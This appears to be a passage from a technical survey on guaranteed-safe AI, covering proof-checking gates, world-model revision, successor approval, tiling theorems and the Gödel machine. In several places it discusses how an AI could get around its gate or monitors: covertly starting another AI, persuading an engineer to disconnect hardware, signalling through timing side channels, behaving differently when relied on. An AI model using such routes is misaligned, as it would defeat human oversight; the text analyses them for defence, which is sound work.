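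A limit on proof length also weakens the obstacle. Gödel's theorem prevents T from proving that T′ contains no contradiction, but it doesn't prevent T from proving that T′ contains none with at most *k* symbols. With such a proof, T could justify relying on short proofs in T′ about a limited number of time steps, since a violation within those steps would produce a fairly short contradiction. The obvious way to get such a proof is to check every text of up to *k* symbols. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 symbols even if each symbol is only a 0 or a 1, so a practical proof would need a much better method.

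*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem about Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" in *k* symbols. By Löb's theorem, T also proves φ, but nobody has worked out exactly how many more symbols the proof of φ may need. According to *Math for AI safety*, an explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". If a gate limits proof length, such a bound would show whether the proof of φ is short enough to use.

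The known examples of extreme speed-up are mostly statements that logicians designed for the purpose, so they are weak evidence that safety proofs would benefit as much. In Milawa, the proof of the theorem that Davis and Myreen measured became about 300 times smaller between Levels 2 and 11, although the logic and its axioms stayed the same. So it would make sense to try better proof rules and conservative extensions before a stronger theory. If the proofs are still too long, Con(T) is the natural axiom to add, because anyone who trusts the gate's present logic to be sound already believes it.

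## Revising the world model

A gate can keep the same logic for decades, but its world model has to change when people replace pipes, sensors drift, or engineers find mistakes in old measurements. The builders will therefore revise the model far more often than the proof checker or its axioms, and each time they need to know which safety proofs they can still rely on.

### When old proofs carry over

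A very coarse model of a water tank describes the level as low, middle, high or overflowing. A controller checks the level every hour, opens the drain if the level is high and shuts it otherwise. In the old model, the level each hour either stays the same or moves one step, up if the drain is shut and down if it is open. The table lists the levels that can follow each level under this controller, first in the old model and then in two possible revisions.

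| Level now | Old model | Stronger drain | Second supply pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, middle | low, middle | low, middle, high |
| Middle | middle, high | middle, high | middle, high, overflowing |
| High | middle, high | middle | middle, high |

The safety proof for the old model is short. The tank starts low, and every step from low, middle or high leads to one of these three levels, so the tank never overflows. The three levels form what computer scientists call an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains the starting state and that no step leaves.

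In the first revision, engineers have fitted a stronger drain, and in the new model opening it always lowers the level. This change removes one possibility and adds none, so the old model *over-approximates* the new one, meaning that everything possible in the new model is also possible in the old one. The old proof covered every sequence of levels in the old model, so it also covers every sequence in the new one, and nobody has to redo it.

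The same reasoning works for probabilities. If the old model allows every probability distribution that the new one allows, the highest probability of an overflow in the old model is at least as high as in the new one, so an old upper bound still holds. The reasoning does not work for claims that something is possible. For example, the old model allows the level to stay high for two hours in a row, but the new one does not.

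In the second revision, a new supply pipe can raise the level by two steps in an hour while the drain is shut. This adds two possible changes in level that the old proof did not consider. One of them goes from middle straight to overflowing, so the controller is no longer safe. The builders could replace it with one that also opens the drain at the middle level, but they would need a new proof.

A revision can also invalidate a proof when the controller is still safe. Suppose a float valve lets the second pipe run only when the tank is low. The revision then adds only the step from low to high. The old proof does not cover this step, but the proof is easy to repair because the step ends in a state that satisfies the old invariant. A gate that stores the invariant behind each approval can often update the approval by checking only the steps that a revision adds.

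The new model may describe the tank differently from the old one. If it records the level in litres, the builders first have to assign each number of litres to low, middle, high or overflowing. The old proof carries over if every step in the new model matches a step that the old, coarser model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues call the old model in this case a *sound abstraction* of the new one. A revision may also change the concepts used in the specification, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. People then have to restate the specification before they can rerun any proof.

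### Wider and narrower models

For future proposals, adding possibilities to the world model is safer than removing them. A plan that is safe in a wider model is also safe in a narrower one, so a gate with a wider model accepts no plan, dangerous or otherwise, that it would have rejected before. This is the same condition that made a new proof checker a safe replacement for an old one. The gate may, however, reject some useful plans that it would have accepted before. Removing possibilities preserves existing proofs, but it may let the gate accept dangerous plans that it would have rejected before.

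A narrower model allows the gate to approve plans it used to reject. Once the model assumes that an open drain always lowers the level, the AI can propose to fill the tank to the high level just before a storm. If leaves have blocked the drain, the tank overflows despite a valid proof. In the extreme case, a faulty model allows no next step at all. The claim that the tank never overflows after the first hour is then true of every plan, because the model contains no later state in which the tank could overflow, so the gate will approve any plan.

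The builders can catch the crudest mistakes with two tests. They can require a proof that the model always allows at least one next step, and they can check that it allows everything in the tank's records. Neither test shows that the model allows everything that could happen, so a narrower model always needs further evidence.

### Evidence decides, not logic

Suppose the records show that the tank rose by two steps in an hour. The old model excludes this, so no proof within that model can justify a change that allows it. The builders also cannot add the observation as an axiom without first withdrawing the old model. If T already contained the old model as axioms about the real tank, adding the observation would make T inconsistent, and T would then prove that every plan is safe.

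The old proofs still show that the tank never overflows in the old model, but this is no longer a reason to believe anything about the real tank.

This resembles the Löbian obstacle, since in both cases the present system cannot approve its own replacement, but the cause is different. Changing the model does not require T to prove its own soundness or that of a stronger theory, and T can prove statements about the old and new models equally well. The missing information is a fact about the plumbing, which someone has to learn by inspecting the pipes because no stronger logic would supply it.

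When the builders install the gate, they still have to decide whether to trust later people, or a learning system, to revise its model. They cannot judge the revisions in advance, because if they knew what the revisions would be, they would make them now, so they need some reason to expect that a later, better-informed reasoner will hold better beliefs.

Probability theory gives a reason to trust the later reasoner's beliefs if that reasoner differs only in having more observations. Suppose the builders think there is a 30% chance that a second pipe exists, and an inspector will find out tomorrow. There is then a 30% chance that they will become certain the pipe exists and a 70% chance that they will become certain it does not. Their expected belief tomorrow is therefore 30%, the same as today, and they have good reason to prefer tomorrow's belief because it will reflect what the inspector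 found.

But this theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. People often revise a world model because of a long calculation rather than a new measurement. They may discover, for instance, that equations they have used for years imply a pressure wave in the pipes. An ideal reasoner would have known this all along, so the standard theory doesn't explain why the later belief is better.

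### A probability that can refer to itself

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way for a reasoner to have beliefs about its own beliefs without contradicting itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that a consistent theory that includes arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true".

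Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with a probability P(φ) for each sentence φ, including sentences about P. Their *reflection principle* requires that for all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The reasoner knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. To see why the precision matters, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5".

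- If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of this. But this is what G states, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that too. It would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, the reasoner is certain only that P(G) lies in every small interval around 0.5. It does not know whether P(G) is below 0.5, so it can consistently give G a probability of 0.5.

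They proved that a P with this property exists, but their proof does not provide a way to compute it.

An agent that uses P can trust a successor that uses the same P, since it knows roughly what the successor believes. But Fallenstein and Soares reported that this trust leads to the same endless postponement as in the procrastination paradox. In a simple version, a sensor on the tank needs recalibrating once, on any day. The agent recalibrates it on day *n* only if it is less than 99% confident that it will do so on some later day. Let L(*n*) be the sentence "the agent recalibrates the sensor after day *n*".

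1. Suppose P(L(*n* + 1)) is below 0.99. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain that it will recalibrate the sensor on day *n* + 1. That day comes after day *n*, so P(L(*n*)) = 1.
2. Suppose instead that P(L(*n* + 1)) is at least 0.99. If the agent recalibrates the sensor after day *n* + 1, it also does so after day *n*. Therefore P(L(*n*)) is at least 0.99.

Either way, P(L(*n*)) is at least 0.99. This holds for every *n*, so the agent never recalibrates the sensor, although it is always at least 99% confident that it will. People who maintain a world model face the same temptation to delay, because their successors will always know more than they do. They can remove this temptation by setting a fixed date for the next revision.

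### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues took a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner's beliefs change from day to day as it thinks, and a computer can in principle calculate them.

The reasoner's beliefs are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day, a slow process publishes more theorems of T, and traders bet on sentences that it has not yet settled. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that a computer can run efficiently exploits the market.

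Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm. On each day *n*, it combines a growing number of traders into one, keeps each within a budget, and finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The gains over all days add up to less than $1, so neither the combined trader nor any of its members can exploit the market.

A logical inductor's present belief soon comes close to the average of what it expects to believe later. A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes a reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 50% but expects its later self to be certain of the wrong answer. The later self will give the sentence 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false, so the average is still 50%.

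The *self-trust* theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass". If a logical inductor learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it now considers φ at least about 95% likely, even if it previously thought φ improbable. This is a probabilistic relative of the reflection schema, with "T proves φ" weakened to "I will be confident of φ" and "φ is true" weakened to "φ is likely".

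The rough version has an exception. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that its later probability will be 0.5 or more, it can conclude that φ is false, so it should not agree with its later self. The exact theorem therefore assumes that the inductor's information about the later probability is slightly blurred, because the theorem would be false with a sharp cut-off.

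*Logical Induction* contains a similar result about consistency. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that reasons in PA comes to believe that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to any length that a computer can specify. But it never becomes certain that ZFC, or even PA, is consistent, which would rule out such proofs of every length. Mathematicians trust ZFC in a similar way, from long experience and without a proof.

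### How far the self-trust theorem reaches

The theorem has serious limits for a gate because it describes what happens in the long run and guarantees nothing about any particular day. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. If the builders revised the world model that day, the theorem would not help them.

They also cannot work out how long to wait. No computer can calculate, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the inductor's probability is that close to 1 if T proves the sentence. Such a calculation would let us decide whether T proves any given sentence, which no program can do in general. We would search for a proof while watching for a day on which the probability was lower than the calculation allowed for a theorem. The first search would succeed if T proves the sentence, and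 the second would succeed if it does not, because the probability would then settle below 1.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* adds that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about. The theorem also covers only a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, so it does not apply to a new model from an AI with other aims, or to a reasoner whose memory someone has altered. Because it concerns beliefs and not decisions, it does not by itself stop an agent from postponing a task forever.

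The theorem shows that a reasoner can trust its later beliefs without the contradiction that Löb's theorem would cause for proofs. This is an advance in theory, but it does not justify letting a gate adopt new models automatically.

### Approving a revision in practice

People therefore have to approve revisions, and the evidence they need depends on what is being modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one system could use very reliable models of its sensors and weaker models of its effects on society. For human behaviour, they recommend listing possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them, instead of predicting what people will do. Such a model needs revising less often because it rules out fewer behaviours.

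Once the builders have a candidate model, they could handle the existing approvals in order of difficulty:

1. Check whether the old model over-approximates the new one. If it does, every old safety proof still applies.
2. If it does not, check the added steps against the invariants stored with each approval.
3. Where this fails, ask the AI for a new proof or a new controller, and keep the fallback policy in control until the gate accepts one.

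All three are mechanical, so only the model itself requires human judgement.

The fallback policy may depend on the old model too. In the ten-hour drain repair, the pump could prevent an overflow as long as *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100. Suppose the tank contains 80 cubic metres with six hours left, so the sum is 98. A sensor then shows that 6 cubic metres are entering every hour, instead of at most 5. The condition becomes *L* + 4*h* ≤ 100 in the revised model, and the sum rises to 104. Running the pump at full power is still the best response, but it no longer guarantees safety. In the worst case, people have five hours to find a second pump before the tank is full.

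One remedy is to verify the fallback policy against a wider world model than the one used to verify the AI's own plans. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system a separate world model with weaker assumptions about its surroundings, and a smaller specification that it must meet even in situations its designers didn't plan for. If the tank's backup had allowed for 6 cubic metres an hour from the start, the initial sum would have been 60 + 4 × 10 = 100, and the gate would have required the AI to run the pump at full power immediately. The repair would have stayed safe but cost more.

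### How often to revise

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues helps show how much revisions matter. It is only about 0.37 when ε = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000.

The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. Without that condition, the errors could fall on different steps in different possible futures, and nearly every future could contain one. The only general bound would be 1 − *n*ε, which is zero for these numbers.

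Dividing the 10,000 steps into ten periods does not improve the bound if the builders only verify the same system again after each period. Each period is safe with a probability of at least about 0.905, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.37 again. But if each revision halves ε, the bound for all ten periods rises to about 0.82.

Justifying a small ε takes a lot of evidence. If the steps are independent and the model has never been wrong in *N* of them, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/*N*. Supporting ε = 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 steps without an error. That evidence applies only while the AI behaves as it did when people collected the data, and an AI that looks for gaps in the model may behave differently.

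### World models that agents learn

Expert revision may be too slow for an agent in a changing environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and keep verifying those models as they learn. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

Its running example is a warehouse delivery robot that has learned its model mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that the model predicts is safe. The data contain no forklifts on the shortcut, because the robot has hardly ever been there. Delgrange wants the model to include an estimate of its error in each region, updated as data arrive, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. The estimate would also limit how far ahead the robot may plan. Under the bound above, a 99% guarantee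 allows about 100 steps if ε is 0.0001, but only about 10 if ε is 0.001.

Delgrange also builds on an existing method called *safe policy improvement*. The agent keeps a set of all the models that fit its data, and changes its policy only if the new policy is provably no worse than a baseline in every model. This condition is the target theorem of the suggester-verifier architecture, applied to many models at once. As data rule out models, the set shrinks and the earlier guarantees still hold. If someone rearranges the warehouse, the true model may no longer be in the set, in which case the guarantees lapse. Delgrange acknowledges that present methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

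Delgrange suggests that a language model write a new world model, as a short program, for situations the agent has never met. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise the program. When a corridor is blocked, the language model would also revise the specification. This could make adaptation much faster, but the verifier would confirm only that the program and the specification fit each other. The program could pass the check because the language model had left forklifts out of it.

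Training could make the problem worse, because Delgrange proposes rewarding the language model when verification succeeds. Leaving out a hazard is often the easiest way to make a plan verifiable, so the reward would favour world models that are too narrow unless something else penalised them for missing real events.

In this design, the verifier changes together with the agent and is "no longer an external auditor". This gives up the separation that guaranteed-safe AI relies on. To keep that separation, builders could let the agent widen its model freely but require human approval for every narrower model and every change to the safety specification. The robot would then avoid a new hazard immediately, but would have to wait for permission to use the shortcut.

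## Approving a successor AI system

People will probably replace the AI behind a gate more often than the gate itself, and they may let the current AI design or train its successor. How much anyone has to prove about the successor depends on whether it will run behind the existing gate, behind its own copy of the gate elsewhere, or without a gate.

### Behind the same gate

Suppose the AI that operates a tank's drain trains a more capable AI to replace it. If the successor sends its proposals to the same gate, nobody has to prove anything about the successor, because the gate checks each proposal on its merits. The builders can even connect a successor whose goals nobody knows. If it submits few useful proposals, they can bring back the old AI.

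The training still needs a safety proof. It uses computers and perhaps a network, so the world model has to cover what a partly trained AI could do with them. A more capable successor is also better at finding whatever the world model leaves out, so there is good reason to extend the world model before connecting the successor.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that people must recheck their guarantees once a revised system starts selecting later successors. An unchanged external gate is an exception because its guarantee never depended on the AI. The warning would apply if the successor could also relax the gate's rules.

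### With its own copy of the gate

Suppose a second waterworks wants to use the successor, and the first gate has to approve the installation. If the first gate required a proof that the successor will never let the second tank overflow, that proof would need the reflection schema, since the successor's actions will be safe only because its own gate will have checked them.

The gate can ask for a more modest claim instead:

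the successor takes an action *a* only if its gate has accepted a proof in T of Safe(*a*).

This claim is about a computer's program and its connections, and it doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. The claim implies □Safe(*a*) for every action *a* the successor takes. People then infer Safe(*a*) from □Safe(*a*) because they believe T is sound.

A commenter in an online discussion of the 2013 tiling paper suggested much the same for self-modifying agents. Each agent would show only that its successor acts on proofs in T that its actions are safe, and builds no further successor without these restrictions. An agent that follows this suggestion never concludes that its successor is safe, so someone outside the agent has to accept the rule on its behalf. This is a serious problem for an agent on its own, but a gate's builders can accept the rule for it.

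The wording of the rule matters. Suppose the builders call an action *acceptable* if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Writing ψ(*a*) for "*a* is acceptable", we get

ψ(*a*) ↔ Safe(*a*) ∨ □ψ(*a*).

The second half of this definition gives T ⊢ □ψ(*a*) → ψ(*a*). By Löb's theorem, T then proves ψ(*a*) for every action, including one that floods the town. Separate rules for ordinary actions and for successors avoid this:

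- For an ordinary action *a*, the AI must prove Safe(*a*).
- To install a successor, the AI must prove that the successor will act only on valid proofs, in T, that its own actions meet these same two rules.

If T is sound, people can show by induction that no successor in any generation takes an unsafe ordinary action. The first gate accepts an installation only with a proof, so the successor acts only on valid proofs. Since T is sound, those proofs have true conclusions, and the same reasoning applies to the next generation.

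An AI could try to get around the second rule by starting a new AI through an ordinary action, such as emailing a file to a computer that runs it. The builders therefore have to treat every action that could start another AI as an installation.

A program can easily confirm, by comparing files, that the new computer holds an exact copy of the checker. Proving that the successor cannot bypass the checker is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every other route from the successor to the pump, including a forgotten remote-control port and an engineer whom the successor persuades to disconnect something.

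The world model also has to fit the new site. If the first tank's inflow never exceeds 5 cubic metres an hour but the second tank's can reach 8, a plan proved safe under a copied model can still overflow the second tank. The two systems may also affect each other. Suppose each gate lets its AI pump up to 5 cubic metres an hour into a shared channel that can carry 8. Each AI can prove its plan safe by assuming the other pump is off, but the channel will flood if both pump at their limits. Installing the second system therefore requires revising the first one's world model too.

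### Without a gate

Some successors will have to work without a gate, perhaps because they control a machine that cannot wait for a proof check. People then have to verify the successor's behaviour in advance for every input it might receive. Nobody can list its future actions, so this requires Vingean reflection. The Löbian obstacle returns only if the successor's safety depends on what it proves.

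Neural networks are hard to verify mostly because of their size. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula. A verifier could check each combination separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

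Faster methods track only the range of values each unit can produce. Suppose two units both output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. A correct method of this kind never approves an unsafe network, but it may fail to approve a safe one. Verifiers can combine the two approaches by splitting the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide.

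This works best for small networks with few inputs and a precise requirement, such as a limit on a pump's speed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as infeasible in 2026. For a large language model, people would also have to state mathematically what counts as harmful text, which nobody knows how to do.

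Conventional programs are better candidates for proof than trained networks. Anthropic and Theorem's work with Claude shows that AI can already prove that many conventional programs do not crash, though that is a modest requirement. Where the task allows it, an AI could write its successor as a conventional program instead of training a network.

Developers of self-improving AI systems mostly rely on tests. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can rewrite the code that directs its language model, but it still depends on external benchmarks to judge the result. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites experiments in which such measures became less valid as systems and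 their evaluations changed together, and evidence that alignment-related results can shift over a limited series of updates. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence about a successor many updates later.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A single proof can cover an endless series of successors when the program is a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself. Adam Chlipala (2026), in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, proposes using such a compiler to study self-improvement. A compiler is correct if the program it produces always behaves like the program it was given. Chlipala, who builds verified compilers, chose this example partly because correctness is easy to define.

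Let *s* be the compiler's source code. Suppose people have proved that *s* describes a correct compiler, and suppose their first working version, C₀, is also correct.

1. C₀ compiles *s* to produce C₁. Since C₀ is correct, C₁ behaves as *s* describes, so C₁ is a correct compiler.
2. C₁ compiles *s* to produce C₂, which is correct for the same reason.
3. By induction, every later version Cₙ is correct.

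T can prove "for every *n*, Cₙ is correct" as one theorem. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because a compiler's correctness doesn't depend on anything the compiler has proved. The proof also satisfies the Vingean constraint, since it covers every program the compiler might receive without anyone having to predict which optimisations the compiler will find.

If the compiler always gave the same output for the same input, this loop would soon stop producing improvements. C₁ and C₂ both behave as *s* describes, so they would compile *s* to the same program, and C₃ would be identical to C₂. Chlipala instead wants a compiler that searches large spaces of alternative programs on many processors at once. A faster version can search further in the same time and may find a still faster one.

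Verified compilers exist, but few can compile themselves. CompCert cannot, because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's language. Chlipala considers CakeML probably the best-known verified compiler that can compile itself. None of the earlier verified compilers he discusses combines self-compilation with the large parallel search he has in mind. He also expects the work to have commercial value, because better compilers reduce how much hardware AI companies need.

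The main weakness of the analogy is that a compiler's successor has the same job as its predecessor. People want an AI's successor to make different and better decisions, so a proof that it behaves like its predecessor would show that it had not improved. Chlipala acknowledges that covering the full scope of AI safety will take more work. He also doubts whether systems based mostly on deep learning will meet a good definition of alignment, and suggests designing AI systems that are easier to specify and verify.

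### One formal system for every generation

In the discussion below his post, Chlipala states a principle that also applies to other successors. People choose one formal system at the start, including its language, its rules and a procedure for checking proofs. Every new program then comes with a proof in that system, or with a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody has to develop a new system or prove that it is consistent.

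He was replying to a reader who hoped to overcome the Löbian obstacle with the logician Dan Willard's *self-justifying* systems. These theories can prove their own consistency, in a suitable sense, because they are too weak to prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's second theorem does not apply to arithmetic that weak. Under Chlipala's principle, such theories are unnecessary because trust in the formal system comes from the people who choose it.

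The commenter who proposed that each agent pass on a rule about proofs in T worried that this would stop later agents from improving their logic, and asked whether the drawback was too severe. For a gate, the drawback seems minor, because ordinary safety claims rarely need stronger axioms and people can still adopt new ones on their own judgement. A later copy of the gate that keeps the old logic is no less safe than earlier copies, though it may reject some proposals that a newer logic would let it accept.

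A fixed logic also doesn't stop the AI from studying other logics. The AI can invent a stronger theory, use it to look for good plans, and then try to prove those plans safe in T. It has to give up only the plans whose safety it cannot prove in T within the gate's limits on time and memory.

However, no world model of a waterworks will stay accurate through a long series of successors. Chlipala's compiler largely avoids this difficulty because the meaning of a programming language changes only when people decide to change it.

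### Harmless choices that leak secrets

Chlipala warns that a program can satisfy its specification and still do damage through choices the specification leaves open. Computer scientists call this freedom *nondeterminism*. His example is an email server that may list a user's messages in any order. The server could use the order to leak information from the boss's inbox, and every list would still be correct. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a single reply could leak more than 20 bits.

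A compiler has even more freedom, since many different programs compute the same result. If it serves several customers, it could reveal one customer's source code through the way it translates another's. Banning all such freedom would also prevent the compiler from finding new optimisations.

Secrets can also escape through *side channels*, such as how long an answer takes, so requiring a fixed answer is not enough either. Even if two answers take equally long, the server may write to memory in a different order for each, and a spy who rents space on the same machine might notice. The Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities are well-known examples. A gate that checks only the content of proposals has the same weakness, since an AI could send a message by varying the pauses between them. Releasing approved proposals at fixed times would close this particular channel.

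Chlipala's tentative solution is to define a menu of deterministic behaviours, each safe, and let the system choose exactly one, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". One of his projects uses a similar idea to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks. Each time the compiler runs, it must choose one behaviour, which may depend only on non-secret information.

The same approach could work for a successor without a gate. If people have verified 1,024 policies and the old AI selects one, the choice itself conveys at most 10 bits, and the successor then stays within the chosen policy. This helps only if the people who write the list think of every way a policy could affect the world, including through its running time and memory use.

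### Whether the AI needs the general argument

Around the time of the 2013 tiling paper, Benja Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt debated online whether a self-improving AI has to overcome the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, thought existing verification methods were a better place to start.

A program that chooses its actions with one routine may consider switching to another. It may be impossible to decide whether an arbitrary new routine is better, but Steinhardt pointed out that the program can choose a routine that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and allow a step from one group to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. A computer can then check every path, as it can for the model of a tank with four levels. Steinhardt added that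 one could also require a proof of safety with each change.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this requirement. The difficulty arose with a long series of AIs, each designed by the one before. The millionth might use principles that nobody understands today, so people could not examine its workings in advance. They would have to argue that it is safe because its predecessor builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. The first AI would need the same argument to approve the second. Fallenstein observed that Steinhardt himself inferred "this change is safe" from "there is a proof that this change is safe", without expecting the AI to be able to do the same.

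They also disagreed about how much informal reasoning can justify. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain making billions of changes to itself. Fallenstein expected it either to lose its values or to stop early, because ordinary reasoning could not justify enough confidence in each change. Steinhardt objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and that MIRI had not supported it with concrete examples. When Fallenstein asked, Steinhardt agreed that human reasoning makes it likely that there is another safe method to which Löb's theorem does not apply.

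Another participant described a robot that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The participant asked whether the module would have to reject a proposal to replace one sorting routine in the robot's code with a faster one. It would not, because the two routines give the same results, and proving this involves no claims about what the robot will later prove. The participant also asked a harder question, whether changes of this kind are enough for significant improvement.

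Another suggestion was to run each successor in simulation and look for situations where it behaves differently from its predecessor. This avoids Löb's theorem, but it covers only the situations people try, and a capable successor might recognise that it is in a simulation.

Guaranteed-safe AI partly answers Fallenstein's objection. People make the general argument themselves, and each AI has to prove only that its successor has an intact gate. But the millionth AI must still prove in T that every action is safe, using a world model and a specification that people have approved. That may be acceptable for a power grid, where Steinhardt's methods also look promising. The objection remains strong for an AI meant to go far beyond what people can model.

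### The search for tiling theorems

Demski's research programme addresses what an AI would choose to do with its safeguards. Demski and colleagues say that one agent *trusts* another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They see several uses for theorems about such trust. An AI that trusts its later self has no motive to remove its safeguards, and one that trusts people has no motive to interfere when they want to change it. The theorems might also show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

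This is relevant to a gate because the gate blocks actions but does not change the AI's motives. Demski and colleagues think it prudent to study tiling even for systems that supposedly cannot modify themselves.

Their 2025 theorems are about agents that follow updateless decision theory. Some of these agents' actions modify their own policy by fixing the response to another observation. The first theorem assumes that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. The two policies have the same expected utility, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

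Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses all its responses at once has no later decisions to trust. Their second theorem covers an agent that chooses each response separately, and such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4 on average and green $2, so it presses red again.

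An agent like this might want to modify itself to coordinate better. The theorem rules this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues admit that this amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* restates a third theorem, which relies on the agent's more specific confidence that leaving a later response to its future calculation will turn out at least as well as fixing any particular response now. This is closer to Vingean reflection, because the agent can trust the calculation without knowing its result. But the theorem also assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and that each modification changes only one response.

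*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove the first of these assumptions. In one version, the agent learns from experience, and its average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. To guarantee this, the agent must keep trying every combination of the ordinary actions in the model, though less and less often. That would be unacceptable if one of those actions could flood a town. The proofs also assume that the agent and its modified version share one system of beliefs. The note leaves open the case of a separately built successor, which would have its own system of beliefs.

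Some researchers doubt that updateless agents tile in general. *In defense of open minded UDT* calls the claim that they do only a conjecture, and a commenter on the post argues that it is probably false. The 2025 theorems do not refute this argument, because they assume away the coordination problems that might lead an agent to change itself. Tiling also does not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent with harmful goals may keep them just as reliably.

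The case for continuing work on tiling theorems is that they would protect against different failures than a gate would. If an AI found a flaw in the gate's world model, it would matter a great deal whether the AI wanted to exploit that flaw. But the theorems are still about small idealised agents, and their authors describe them as mathematical sketches, so they don't yet justify relaxing any of the gate's checks.

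### Trust for a limited time

A less ambitious aim is to trust a successor only for a limited number of steps. People could approve it for *H* steps if the chance that it violates the specification during those steps is at most δ. After that, it needs a new approval. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models self-improvement as a series of updates that a gate accepts or rejects. It recovers guarantees through different bounds, on the evaluation and on the number of possible proposals.

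A horizon makes proofs easier, because they no longer have to cover what the successor does in the distant future, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose people want at most a 1% chance of a violation in a million steps, and approve each successor for 1,000 steps. They will give 1,000 approvals, so each can carry a risk of about one in 100,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence from tests alone, they need about 300,000 independent runs without a violation, or 300 million steps, for every new successor. With a horizon of 100 steps, they need ten times as many runs, each a tenth as long, so the total number of steps is the same.

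The tests also provide little evidence about a successor that behaves differently when it knows people are relying on it. A successor can also use its 1,000 approved steps to prepare something that goes wrong at step 1,001. The approval should therefore also require a proof that the fallback policy can take over safely when the period ends, without any help from the successor.

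## AI systems that propose changes to their own gate

An AI that works behind a gate for years will probably notice ways to improve the gate. The AI might find a bug in the proof checker, a test that wastes time or a limit that is stricter than necessary. If people let the AI propose changes to the gate's rules, they also need a rule for approving those changes, and the AI may eventually propose changes to that rule too.

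### The Gödel machine

The most radical design has no separate gate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a proof searcher and a possibly mediocre routine for dealing with its environment. Its axioms describe the computer it runs on, its own initial code, known facts about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for the computing resources used.

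The proof searcher tries out new programs together with possible proofs. It is looking for a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program).

When the machine proves that a new program would be better by the standards of its current utility function, it runs that program. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function itself.

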